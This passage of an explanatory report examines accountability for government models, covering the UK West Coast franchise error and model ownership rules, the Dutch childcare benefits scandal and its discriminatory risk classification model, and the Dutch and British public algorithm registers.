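- the people using it understand its risks, limitations and main assumptions;
- they are using its results appropriately.

The model SRO does not have to be a technical specialist, but must be senior enough to take responsibility and know enough to ask the right questions. If a department wants to use the model for a new purpose, the SRO has to confirm that it is suitable. Under this rule, an SRO in the West Coast case would have had to approve the economic model for setting loans, and so would have had good reason to ask what its output meant and whether the figures were in 2010 prices. The third confirmation might also have exposed the committee's decision to depart from the model's results.

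A model SRO has more power in one respect than the SRO of a major project. Natalie Jones at One Login can only recommend a pause to her permanent secretary, whereas a model that lacks its SRO's approval should not be used until the problems are fixed. This power is clearest before the model is in use. Afterwards, the SRO may have to approve the model again if circumstances change, but that depends on someone noticing the change.

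The review expected the model SRO to come from the senior management of the people who built the model, ran it or relied on its results. It did not require the SRO to be independent, whereas banks have separate teams to validate their models. An SRO from the franchise team would have faced the same deadline as everyone else, because Virgin's contract was due to expire on 9 December 2012. Laidlaw concluded that the department had put the timetable ahead of the quality of the competition. The review let departments skip appropriate checks when they unavoidably ran out of time, provided they admitted it.

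The review's advice on blame was mixed. Some of the organisations it consulted said that serious consequences for the people responsible encouraged better checking. The review also favoured a "no-blame" culture, and described a department whose modellers met regularly to explain errors they had found. A department can combine the two by punishing people for neglecting checks but not for reporting mistakes. Hayle's interviews with project SROs suggest this is hard to achieve, since some became less open about problems when they feared a public hearing.

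Publishing a model is another way to find its faults. The Department of Energy and Climate Change had put its 2050 Calculator, which explores ways of cutting Britain's emissions, online with its assumptions. More than 150,000 people used it, and experts around the world checked it for free. The Department for Transport had refused to show bidders its model, partly because it feared they would challenge it. The bidders had millions of pounds at stake, so they would have checked the model thoroughly and might well have found the inflation error before the award.

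### The Aqua Book

After the review, the Treasury published the Aqua Book, the government's guide to producing quality analysis. Its current edition divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and explains what it is for, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver decides whether the checking was good enough. In the West Coast case, the project team was in effect the commissioner, and the department's rail analysts were the analysts. People told the inquiry that the model had been reviewed internally, but Laidlaw found no documents showing what the reviews covered, so it is hard to say whether anyone acted as assurer.

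The latest edition also covers AI and machine learning models, which are harder to check. A reviewer could follow the West Coast calculation step by step and find the missing adjustment for inflation. A machine learning model derives its rules from data and often has no comparable step to inspect, so the assurer has to rely more on testing the model's results against cases where the right answer is known. The SRO's second confirmation is also harder to give, because users can hardly understand a model's limitations if its developers are unsure of them.

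### Whether departments complied

Departments first reviewed their own progress in the summer of 2014, and Macpherson (2015) published the findings the following March in *Review of quality assurance of government analytical models*. Some departments also published lists of their models. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills published *BIS business critical models* (2014) in June, and the Ministry of Defence published *Business critical models* (2014) the same year. In September the Cabinet Office (2014) published a list that it promised to update regularly. The web page records no update since and mentions no later lists, though the Cabinet Office may have issued some elsewhere.

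The review's original recommendation on lists of models was weak. It said accounting officers should confirm in their annual reports that they had a suitable system for checking business-critical models and that they used it. But it said only that they "may wish to confirm" that an up-to-date list of these models existed and was public.

Nine years later the results were patchy. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' central registers. Only nine of the 17 departments it surveyed had published a register. In a sample of 75 models, the auditors found that the public could get no information about 45 (60 per cent).

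The total of 962 is less reliable than it looks, because the auditors found six different definitions of a business-critical model across government. One department might register a model and appoint an SRO for it, while another would leave the same model off its list. This is a serious weakness, since a department has to appoint an SRO only if someone first decides that the model is important enough. The West Coast model could have been missed, because it began as an internal tool for testing a policy and became critical only when officials used it to decide how much money bidders had to put at risk.

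A register cannot show whether a model's senior responsible owner (SRO) does the job. The Department for Transport's organisation charts listed SROs for the West Coast franchise, but the inquiry still struggled to find out who had been in charge. A useful audit would pick a model whose purpose had changed and ask to see the SRO's approval of the new purpose.

### The five questions

The department had designated SROs for the franchise, but nobody clearly held the post when officials chose the model, and no one owned the model itself. After April the whole franchising programme had an SRO, the closest thing to a named owner in this case.

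Some of the warnings reached senior officials. On 30 July, Virgin wrote to the director general responsible for franchising, questioning how the department had assessed the bids and raising the possibility of legal action. The lawyers' more precise concern, that the committee had departed from the published guidance, reached only the project team and the department's own lawyers. None of the warnings mentioned the inflation error, which had not yet been found.

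Committees, ministers and the Treasury each held some of the power to stop the competition. The SRO might have been able to press for a halt, but had withdrawn from the decision by the time the committee considered Virgin's complaints. The department stopped the competition once it understood the errors, before signing a contract.

Virgin's letter of 22 June was the first written statement that the loans were wrong. It challenged the figure and reminded the department of its own guidance. The cancellation came 103 days later. The inflation error took much less time to deal with once PwC was looking, but PwC was looking only because a losing bidder had gone to court. Virgin had a valuable contract to lose, and it could afford lawyers and financial advisers. Few of the families whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended could have afforded them.

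The department suspended several officials and opened personnel investigations. It told Laidlaw's team not to ask staff about their personal accountability, in case this prejudiced the investigations, and his report named no officials.

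## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare benefit, often a year's worth at once. Many had low incomes and far fewer resources than Virgin to fight the government in court. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and it has since recognised tens of thousands. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

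The large debts came from what officials did after selecting a family, under rules that let a small mistake cost it a full year's benefit. Many accounts blame an algorithm, the risk classification model that the benefits agency (Dienst Toeslagen), then part of the tax administration, used to select applications for manual checks. The model discriminated against people without Dutch nationality, but officials also selected many families without it because they suspected the families' childcare provider.

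### How a small mistake became a large debt

Childcare benefit covers part of parents' childcare costs, with the highest share going to parents on low incomes. The agency pays it in advance and settles the final amount later. Until 2010 it prioritised paying on time over checking that claims were correct. That summer its managers began to talk of systematic fraud, although a 2009 internal memo had found many individual cases and little reason to suspect organised fraud. This history comes from the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and the Law"), the report of the lower house's second inquiry into the affair, which examined the causes after a first inquiry in 2020 had established what happened to the parents.

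Until October 2019, caseworkers applied the law so strictly that they could treat a whole claim as unjustified if a document was missing or a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in a year and paid only €1,150 of the €1,200 she had to contribute herself. The agency could reclaim the entire €10,000 over the missing €50.

Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford. The agency refused a plan to anyone it judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. In a letter of 8 December, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, admitted that officials often made that judgement on too little evidence, or only because the debt exceeded a certain amount. The families with the largest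 debts were therefore the most likely to be refused a plan.

The Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, often upheld the strict reading. On 23 October 2019, it ruled instead that the agency had more room to consider individual circumstances, as the government explained in *Herziene antwoorden op de op 21 oktober jl. gestelde vragen*, its revised answers to questions from MPs.

A tax administration team known as CAF ran the group investigations, looking for "facilitators" suspected of helping people to misuse benefits. If the team suspected a childcare provider, the tax administration could check all the parents who used it. The best-known case, CAF-11, concerned the customers of one childminding agency, where inspection reports by the municipal health service supposedly contained signs of fraud. When a team leader finally reviewed the file in May 2019, the records were scattered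 and incomplete, with no clear account of what the investigators had found. The team leader concluded that the investigation had not justified the tax administration's treatment of the parents.

### How the model chose applications

Every month the agency's main computer system prepared a draft decision for each claim. Between April 2013 and November 2019, staff ran the drafts for housing and childcare benefit through the risk classification model before paying the claims. Van Huffelen described the process in an earlier letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 26 November.

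Each application received a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2. Staff sent the highest-scoring applications for manual checking, and the number they sent depended on how many caseworkers were free. The caseworkers did not know the score or the reason for it. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. New claimants received nothing until the check was over, which sometimes took months. Existing claimants kept their old payment but had to wait for any increase.

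Staff trained the model on thousands of past applications that caseworkers had marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave more weight to characteristics that were common among the incorrect ones. For childcare benefit these included income, existing benefit debts, the distance between home and nursery, and whether the parent had a partner. One indicator for housing benefit was whether the rent was divisible by 10, presumably because tenants who gave a round number were less likely to have copied it from the contract.

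The results of new checks went back into the training data. This was a serious flaw because caseworkers judged applications under the all-or-nothing rule, so a claim with one missing document could count as incorrect. The model would therefore have learned to find parents who struggled with paperwork as well as those who claimed too much. Some of the first training examples also came from an internal register of suspected fraud.

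Another indicator recorded whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Dual nationals with Dutch nationality counted as Dutch, but applicants without it received a higher score. Staff had included the indicator partly because of a publicized fraud involving Bulgarians, and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people who were not Dutch. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the agency's explanation, he accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but said they could be in practice.

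The indicator became worse at predicting errors as the model received more examples of correct applications from people who were not Dutch. Staff therefore removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019.

The ministry and the inquiry disagree about how well the agency had tested the indicators. Van Huffelen wrote that in 2013 staff checked each indicator and used only those statistically associated with errors. The Tweede Kamer's committee found that nobody had tested them for validity or reliability. Both accounts could be true, since an indicator can correlate with past decisions even if those decisions were wrong.

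### Whom it selected

In April 2022 the agency compared the people whose applications it had checked after selection by the model with everyone who received the same benefit. The *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives these figures for childcare benefit:

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
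| Median time since the applicant's citizen number was issued | 2 years | 28 years |

For housing benefit, 31 per cent of those selected did not have Dutch nationality, against 7 per cent of all recipients.

The age of a person's citizen number was an indicator too. Most people born in the Netherlands have had a number since childhood, so a recent one usually belongs to an immigrant. According to the agency's own documentation, the indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. Van Huffelen had given it no particular attention in her letters, and the ministry did not tell the data protection authority about it until April 2022.

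These figures do not show how much each indicator contributed. The model combined the indicators, using weights that changed over the years. Poorer parents also receive larger benefits, so any check aimed at large repayments would select more of them. Nationality was still unlawful as an indicator, because the agency could have looked for errors in less intrusive ways. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the data protection authority, told the inquiry that nationality was also irrelevant, because people do not need to be Dutch to receive the benefit.

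*Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), by the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, covers the agency's practices more widely. The tax publisher Nextens reported the institute's finding that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to come under suspicion of fraud. As a result, the tax administration has to prove that it did not discriminate when such a parent complains.

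### What the checks led to

Between 2014 and 2019 the model selected 26,054 childcare applications from 20,022 people, according to the agency's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Caseworkers stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of these cases and reduced it in 24 per cent. They left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. The average award fell by €4,488, from just under €10,000.

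The model led to corrections in more than 60 per cent of cases, but that rate may overstate how good it was at finding errors, because the strict rules let caseworkers stop a benefit when a parent had not sent the right papers. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases in which they stopped childcare benefit, caseworkers had written to ask for documents but never sent a reminder.

By the time of this analysis, the government had at least provisionally recognised 4,451 of the 20,022 selected parents, more than a fifth, as victims of the scandal. They were only a small part of all recognised victims. Some may also have been harmed by a CAF investigation or another check, so even this number could overstate the model's role.

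The agency had other ways of choosing people to check. The simplest was to select anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year, a method borrowed from value added tax supervision. In childcare benefit this picked out parents on low incomes, because they received the largest payments. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. Agency staff did the comparison, and two outside professors reviewed it.

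The study found no sign that caseworkers treated the model's selections more harshly. Caseworkers telephoned the parent, the landlord or the childcare provider in 140 of the model's cases and in 83 of the others. When parents did not fully answer a letter about childcare benefit, caseworkers sent a reminder in 71 of 221 of the model's cases, against 14 of 197 of the others. The comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable, and the study did not examine whether any decision was right. The results fit a system that was harsh to everyone it checked, in which the model's main effect was to select some of those people.

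The model and the CAF investigations were also partly connected. Van Huffelen told parliament in December 2021 that CAF did not use the model. Her successor, Aukje de Vries, corrected this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). A screening team that helped to start CAF investigations had added the risk scores to its assessments. De Vries said in a written answer (Tweede Kamer, 2022) that Van Huffelen had not known this, and that it emerged only after journalists asked questions. As far as the inquiry could tell, CAF used the scores to supplement tips it already had, rather than to find new cases.

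### Two weeks from pilot to launch

The people who had introduced the model testified under oath to the Tweede Kamer's committee. The agency had wanted a way to check applications before paying them. In 2012 it invited the consultancies Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey to propose one, and its management team chose Deloitte. On 12 April 2013 Deloitte presented a plan for scoring applications, and four days later the management team decided to develop it as a pilot.

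On 21 April a television report on benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria caused a political uproar. Four days later, three officials met to discuss the agency's response: Peter Veld, the director-general of the tax administration; Gerard Blankestijn, the director of the benefits agency; and Paul Veringmeier, who led its enforcement and intelligence team. They decided to speed up work on the model, and staff developed, tested and launched it between 27 and 30 April.

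Veringmeier testified that experienced colleagues from supervision, customer service and policy had suggested the indicators. He also said that nobody wrote a functional design or carried out a data protection impact assessment, and that people did not yet talk about such assessments. He thought the model complied with the law because the agency already held the data and was only using it earlier in the process.

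Deloitte's job was to develop the model and make sure the agency could run and validate it alone. Deloitte supplied the statistical method for weighing all the indicators together. Its staff assumed the agency was responsible for data protection, so neither party assessed the risks.

Sander Koemans, a Deloitte manager who had worked on the model, testified that the firm had warned the agency that it was training the model too rarely. He gave the committee an internal Deloitte presentation from 2016, which recorded that the agency had not retrained the model regularly, that its staff did not properly understand the risk scores, and that responsibility for the quality of the selection was inadequate. Meanwhile, the agency was using the scores for more and more purposes. Deloitte and the agency had designed the model to find errors, but officials were treating a high score as a sign of fraud.

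Few people seem to have understood the whole process. The analysts who maintained the model knew how the scores arose but did not handle cases, and the caseworkers did not see the scores. Van Huffelen admitted that the agency had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results but had not thought enough about its purpose or its output as a whole. It began to do so in 2018. In November 2019 an advisory committee asked about the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications, and staff found that 82 per cent came from families with incomes below €20,000, compared with 7 per cent of all other applications.

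The agency last ran the model that month, because it needed the caseworkers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It kept using the last set of scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other authorities. In July 2020 the management team formally ended the model's use, because the agency had not described the privacy risks well enough to comply with European data protection law. The team approved the missing impact assessment in March 2021.

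### The Palmen memo

The most famous warning in the scandal, a memo by Sandra Palmen, concerned the CAF-11 case rather than the model. Palmen joined the benefits agency in September 2016 as its technical coordinator, to build up its professional and legal advice. Late that year a member of the management team asked her to look at CAF-11, partly because the national ombudsman had begun an investigation. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State rejected the tax administration's appeal in the case of one CAF-11 parent, who had won back some benefit and damages. In her memo, Palmen advised the agency to uphold the parents' complaints and offer them compensation.

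PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021) traces what happened to the memo. The ministry commissioned the reconstruction after MPs asked why they had not seen the memo earlier. Palmen emailed it at 10.01 on 13 March to a member of the management team, who forwarded it to a colleague. The colleague replied that it was important and that the director should see it, but asked for one sentence to be changed. Palmen had written that she would have advised against the appeal. The new wording was less personal, stating that the agency could or should have made a different choice.

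The director received the memo at 20.32 the same evening, and the management team discussed it at an away day on 14 March. Ten officials, including Palmen, certainly had it in 2017, and three more may have received paper copies.

The team decided to improve how the agency handled CAF investigations, which led to new process charts in June 2018. It also decided to set up a working group, led by one of its members, to seek a solution with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. The group met on 16 and 23 March and kept no minutes. Palmen attended the second meeting. Members of the group met the lawyer in April and May.

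The talks failed because the agency would not compensate parents until they produced their documents, while the lawyer wanted a single settlement for all her clients. She pointed out that demands for documents had caused much of the trouble. The working group also opposed Palmen's idea of a settlement agreement because parents would give up their right to appeal. This concern was odd, since the parents had a lawyer who could have advised them whether to sign. The lawyer suspended the talks in June 2017. After the ombudsman published a critical report in August, an attempt to revive them failed.

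The management team heard about the group's progress at most once. PwC found no evidence that the memo left the agency before June 2019, or that the director-general of the tax administration, the ministry's top official or a minister received it during the period PwC examined. In its revised answers, the government conceded that the agency had discussed the memo but not followed its recommendations.

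The memo resurfaced on 4 June 2019. Menno Snel, then the state secretary, had just heard how weak the CAF-11 investigation was and wondered whether anyone had doubted it before. A colleague asked Palmen, who sent the memo again. Officials mentioned it in a draft fact sheet for Snel, but three days later a fact sheet on another subject replaced that one. PwC could not establish why, though some interviewees thought it was because the memo had never reached the top of the ministry. On 5 June one official asked another not to circulate the memo or save it in the document system. The official later said this was to avoid confusing the search for its recipients.

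Later investigations missed the memo or left it out:

- Auditors who searched the agency's network drives in 2018 looked at the names of files and folders but not at their contents.
- The government's internal auditor learned of the memo two days before publishing its report in March 2020, and decided that it added nothing to the answer.
- Palmen sent the memo to the ministry for the first parliamentary inquiry in August 2020. The official collecting documents did not pass it on, because it had never reached the deputy director-general or anyone above.

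Because of that last criterion, managers' failure to send the warning upwards perversely became the ministry's reason for not showing it to parliament. MPs eventually found the reference in the draft fact sheet and asked for the memo. They received a redacted copy on 20 October 2020 and the full text on 4 December, more than three and a half years after Palmen wrote it.

PwC interviewed 38 people and had access to the digital files of 53. One member of the 2017 management team refused an interview, and Snel would not let the investigators examine his private phone, which he said contained no work correspondence. PwC did not judge anyone's conduct and identified most officials only by their posts. The ministry had told staff that it would not use the findings to discipline them unless the findings pointed to intent or a possible crime.

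### Consequences for the organisation and for individuals

In 2021 the data protection authority fined the minister of finance, Wopke Hoekstra, €2.75 million as his department's representative. The fine covered the use of nationality in the model and in the search for organised fraud. It also covered records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the agency had no legal basis for keeping.

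Snel resigned in December 2019. The rest of the cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the first inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next cabinet.

What happened to the officials is much less clear. In a debate on 15 January 2025, the MP Stephan van Baarle asked the government to try one last time to reconstruct how the model came about and why it used indicators related to nationality or origin. Pieter Omtzigt, who had pursued the scandal for years, supported him and asked how many officials had faced sanctions.

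The reply came later that month in DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025). Palmen, by then the state secretary responsible for benefits and for compensating the parents, signed it with a colleague. They wrote that too few documents survived to reconstruct the model's origins, and they doubted that another investigation would find more. The inquiry had run into the same problem, having received training data from only 2014 and 2019 and none of the model's results.

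They did not say how many sanctions there had been. They said that discipline was a matter for the ministry's senior officials, and that parliament could instead hold ministers to account, as it had when the cabinet resigned. They also cited the inquiry's conclusion that the cabinet, parliament, the administration and the courts had all failed, and called this a failure of "the collective".

Ministers took responsibility at the top, everyone else shared it, and no one explained what any particular official had done, which is the combination of answers Thompson warned about. Employers have good reasons to keep disciplinary cases private, but publishing the total number of cases would not have identified anyone. Without that number, parliament cannot tell whether the officials who ran the model or handled the memo faced any consequences.

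### No owner, or owners who did not act

The harm may have continued so long either because nobody was really in charge or because the people in charge knew enough to act and did not.

The first fits the model better. Blankestijn and his management team had approved the model and were formally responsible for it, and Veld had helped to decide on its rapid launch. But neither the agency nor Deloitte took charge of data protection, and by 2016 Deloitte could see that responsibility for the quality of the selection was unclear. An official with a duty to check whom the model selected could have found the pattern years earlier, since the agency found it in 2019 as soon as an outside committee asked. But the lack of an owner does not excuse the managers. They launched the model without a design document and did little before late 2019 to find out whom it selected, so Thompson would not accept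 ignorance as an excuse.

In CAF-11, the people responsible clearly knew about the problem. The director read a warning from his own legal expert five days after the country's highest administrative court had ruled against the tax administration. He and his colleagues responded, so it is slightly unfair to say they did not act. They also believed there had been signs of fraud among the parents as well as at the childminding agency, and Snel still assumed so in March 2019. Yet the group the team set up kept no minutes, and the team accepted the group's failure and apparently told nobody above them. Naming an owner would have added little here, because the director already held the post and had read the warning. A duty to report an unresolved warning to the director-general might have helped more.

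Officials could also argue that the law and the courts left them little choice. The Tweede Kamer's committee partly supports this. It found that governments had written badly designed laws, which parliament had passed and then failed to repair. MPs and journalists had pressed for a tougher line on fraud. The committee also concluded that the administrative courts had ignored distressing cases they knew about.

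This helps explain why the all-or-nothing rule survived until 2019, but it is a weaker defence for CAF-11, where the court had ruled against the tax administration. The committee focused more on causes than on individual blame, but it insisted that the events resulted from people's choices and that some officials had shown it was possible to act differently.

### The five questions

The answers for the model differ from those for the recoveries.

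| Question | Risk classification model | CAF-11 and the recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Was someone designated? | The director and management team were responsible for the agency, but there is no record of an owner for the model. | Yes, by post: the director, and one member of the management team for the working group. |
| Did the warning reach them? | The deputy ombudsman raised doubts with the agency in 2013. Deloitte's manager testified that the firm had warned it about retraining, but it is unclear who heard this. | Yes. The director had Palmen's memo within a day. |
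| Could they stop it? | Yes. The management team eventually did. | They could have settled the CAF-11 cases. Ending the all-or-nothing rule meant departing from a reading that the courts upheld. |
| How long did it take? | About four years from Deloitte's 2016 presentation to July 2020. | More than two years from the memo to the end of CAF investigations in summer 2019. The all-or-nothing rule ended that October. |
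| What happened to them? | The ministry paid a fine. The government has not said whether any official faced sanctions. | The cabinet resigned. The government has not said whether any official faced sanctions. |

The starting dates are debatable. The deputy ombudsman said only that the model's rules could discriminate in practice. Counting this as a warning would put the delay at about seven years. For CAF-11, the memo is a late starting point, because a lower court had already ruled for the parent before the tax administration appealed.

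## Public algorithm registers in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch government launched a national Algorithm Register in 2022, partly in response to a motion that the MP Jesse Klaver had proposed after the childcare benefits scandal. Before then it had no national list of its algorithms, so a parent who lost childcare benefit in 2015 could not have looked up the risk classification model. Britain had published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, in November 2021. The government puts the completed records on its website.

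Both registers let people outside government see that an algorithm exists and where to ask about it. British records also give the job title of a senior responsible owner (SRO), which makes them the closest thing either country has to a public list of named owners for algorithms. Dutch entries give an organisation and its contact details. Neither register is complete, so either government may be using algorithms that its register doesn't list.

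### Who has to publish, and what

No law requires Dutch public bodies to use the Algorithm Register. Ministries promised to list their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and the interior ministry encourages other bodies to join. When parliament asked whether registration should become a legal duty, the state secretary, Eddie van Marum, replied in a letter of 9 September 2025 that he did not yet think so (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms, the Algoritmekader, into standards that independent auditors could check organisations against. The leaders of each organisation would then answer for the audit to their elected council or other governing body.

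An organisation that joins has to list its algorithms and sort them into categories. Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) describes these categories. Category A is for high-risk AI systems, as the European Union's AI Act defines them. Category B is for other "impactful" algorithms, including those that select people for checks. The risk classification model would have belonged in A or B. Organisations can publish less important algorithms in category C for openness.

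The government told the Tweede Kamer that organisations could leave out experiments that had not affected the public, and systems whose effects were mainly indirect. Each organisation decides for itself which category a system belongs in, according to a ministerial reply on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site.

Britain's rules are stricter than the Dutch ones but cover fewer organisations. The government made the ATRS mandatory for central departments in February 2024. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the requirement to agencies and other arm's-length bodies that deal with the public. Councils and police forces can take part if they wish. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request listed only two police records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley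 and one from the West Midlands.

A British department has to publish a record if it uses a tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly. A tool that scores or sorts cases counts even if an official takes the final decision. The duty starts at the pilot stage, and the team has to mark the record as retired when it stops using the tool.

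The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. Officials remove whatever they would refuse to release if someone requested the full record. They can usually replace a sensitive detail with a general description. They should leave out the whole record only in rare cases, such as when they could not confirm that the tool exists. Under the policy, departments should also avoid withholding too much to protect suppliers' commercial interests, and should make this clear when they invite bids.

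Models that support broad policymaking usually fall outside the ATRS, including most of those the Aqua Book covers. Under this standard, the West Coast franchise model would arguably have needed a record only once officials began using it to set the bidders' loans, and someone would have had to notice the change in its use.

The ATRS is government policy rather than law. The government enforces it through controls on digital spending, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). A team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds for a tool the ATRS covers.

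The official guidance is more lenient. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires an explanation only from teams whose spending requests have a high risk rating or need closer control, and adds that "answering 'no' will not lead to an automatic rejection". The government may have tightened the process in the year between that guidance and Murray's answer. Even so, spending controls cannot catch a tool that needs little new money, such as HMRC's Child Benefit scheme.

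| | Dutch Algorithm Register | British ATRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Any public body, voluntarily; ministries have promised to list high-risk AI | Central departments and agencies that deal with the public must; others may |
| What it covers | High-risk AI, other impactful algorithms, and anything else an organisation chooses to add | Tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, or deal with the public directly |
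| Legal force | None | Government policy, backed by spending controls |
| Who is responsible | Organisation and contact details | SRO's job title, team, and a team email address |
| Size | 1,450 descriptions in June 2026 | 59 records in May 2025 |

### Finding the owner

*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) defines the entry for the senior responsible owner (SRO) as the official's "role title". According to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for completing the template, the SRO should be accountable for the tool, ideally including how staff use it and not just its technical delivery, and would not usually be the person who runs the project day to day.

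The guidance includes a fictional example of a council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. The algorithm's SRO is the Head of Education Division. A parent could learn from the record that the algorithm only recommends a place, that the admissions team reviews the recommendations, and that a director approves them before families are told. Officers can override the algorithm, and parents have two weeks to appeal. A company called AI Tools UK built the algorithm and helps maintain it.

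The parent could not learn who can suspend the algorithm if it starts sending children to the wrong schools. The council has described how its staff correct individual decisions, which is a different power. The 2021 template had fields for human review, appeals and maintenance, but none for who could suspend the algorithm. The Government Digital Service, which runs the ATRS, revised the template in May 2025 to make the questions clearer and to suit ready-made tools such as large language models.

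Unlike a name, a job title stays correct when someone new takes the post, which matters if SROs for algorithms move on as quickly as those of major projects often do. The guidance recommends a team email address for similar reasons, and because publishing an individual's address could invite phishing. But a title does not show who held the post when a decision was made, whereas a major project's published appointment letter can.

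The guidance includes a question from an imaginary official who is "not sure who the senior responsible owner for the tool is". A team that has to ask this may already be running a pilot that nobody owns. Filling in the form makes the team choose someone, but that person could be an owner in name only if an official picks a suitable title just before the deadline and the person who holds it barely notices. The guidance encourages teams to start the record while they are still designing the tool, which should make this less likely.

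Each department also has a named single point of contact for the ATRS. This person finds the department's algorithms and coordinates the records, but is not accountable for how the algorithms behave.

The Dutch register's public list shows each algorithm's category and status, and any impact assessment its owner has recorded. For example, new care providers fill in a form, and a decision-tree algorithm helps the health inspectorate decide which of them to look at first. The list shows that this algorithm is categorised as "impactful" and is in use, and that the inspectorate has carried out a data protection impact assessment. Full entries can also include contact details and a description of human intervention, but the template has no equivalent of the British field for a senior responsible owner. A care provider who thought the algorithm had treated it unfairly would know which organisation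 to contact but not which official was accountable.

Organisations can also leave some fields blank, which Dutch senators complained about in questions published on Officiële bekendmakingen. In spring 2026, seven of the first ten entries listed in the Algorithm Register had no impact assessment filled in. One of the seven was a high-risk AI system, already in use, that matches candidates to jobs. Its description calls the system's recommendations "objective, explainable and legally compliant", which sounds like the supplier's marketing. Outsiders cannot tell from an empty field whether anyone assessed the system.

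A completed field also does not prove that the safeguard works. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority found in November 2026 that the tax administration could not show meaningful human intervention in decisions involving its algorithms. The tax administration was also doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. It failed to meet the requirements in ten of the twelve areas examined, seven years after the benefits agency last ran the risk classification model.

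### Missing entries

The best evidence on the gaps in the Dutch register comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The court asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. They reported 433, of which only 22 (5 per cent) were in the register.

That percentage makes the register look slightly worse than it was. The 433 systems included 167 experiments still under way and 141 systems that organisations had stopped using. Only 120 were in use, and the register covered at most 22 of them, or 18 per cent. Also, not every system needed an entry. But the auditors relied on what organisations told them, so there may have been more systems than they counted.

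The register has since grown from 675 descriptions at the start of 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, when Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 participating organisations. Recent growth was fastest in December 2025, the month of the ministries' deadline for high-risk AI, when organisations added 81 descriptions. They added between 20 and 34 a month over the next five months. The slowdown could mean that ministries had nearly finished or had lost interest once the deadline passed.

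Organisations that join the register do not have to publish anything. More than 60 of the 342 municipalities had joined but published no descriptions, among them Maastricht, Dordrecht and Deventer, and more than 40 had not joined. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions. These figures are a poor guide to which cities use the most algorithms, because a city with no entries may not have checked which algorithms it uses.

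According to the economic affairs ministry's letter of August 2025, some of its agencies had found more impactful algorithms than they had published. The institute that handles damage from gas extraction in Groningen had found six and published four. The office responsible for strengthening buildings there had found four and published one. The ministry blamed a shortage of skilled staff, who were also needed to replace old computer systems.

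The letter also shows that what gets reported depends heavily on what people count as an algorithm. The CPB, the government's economic forecasting institute, reported that it had none in any category and did not expect to use any in the coming years, which is surprising because its economists forecast with models. Another public body has registered a model that predicts bicycle traffic. The government celebrated the register's thousandth entry, an AI pilot at the board that supervises copyright organisations, in Digital Government's *1000th algorithm published in Algorithm Register* (2025). The total number of entries is therefore a poor guide to whether the important systems are registered.

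Van Marum asked the government's internal auditor to test the quality and completeness of the entries. In March 2026 the data protection authority said it was "concerned about the lack of progress" in several areas, including the registration of government algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported in October that entries were still incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot. Municipalities often buy the software they use for services such as benefits and permits. Their staff may not realise it contains an algorithm, and may need the supplier's help to describe one.

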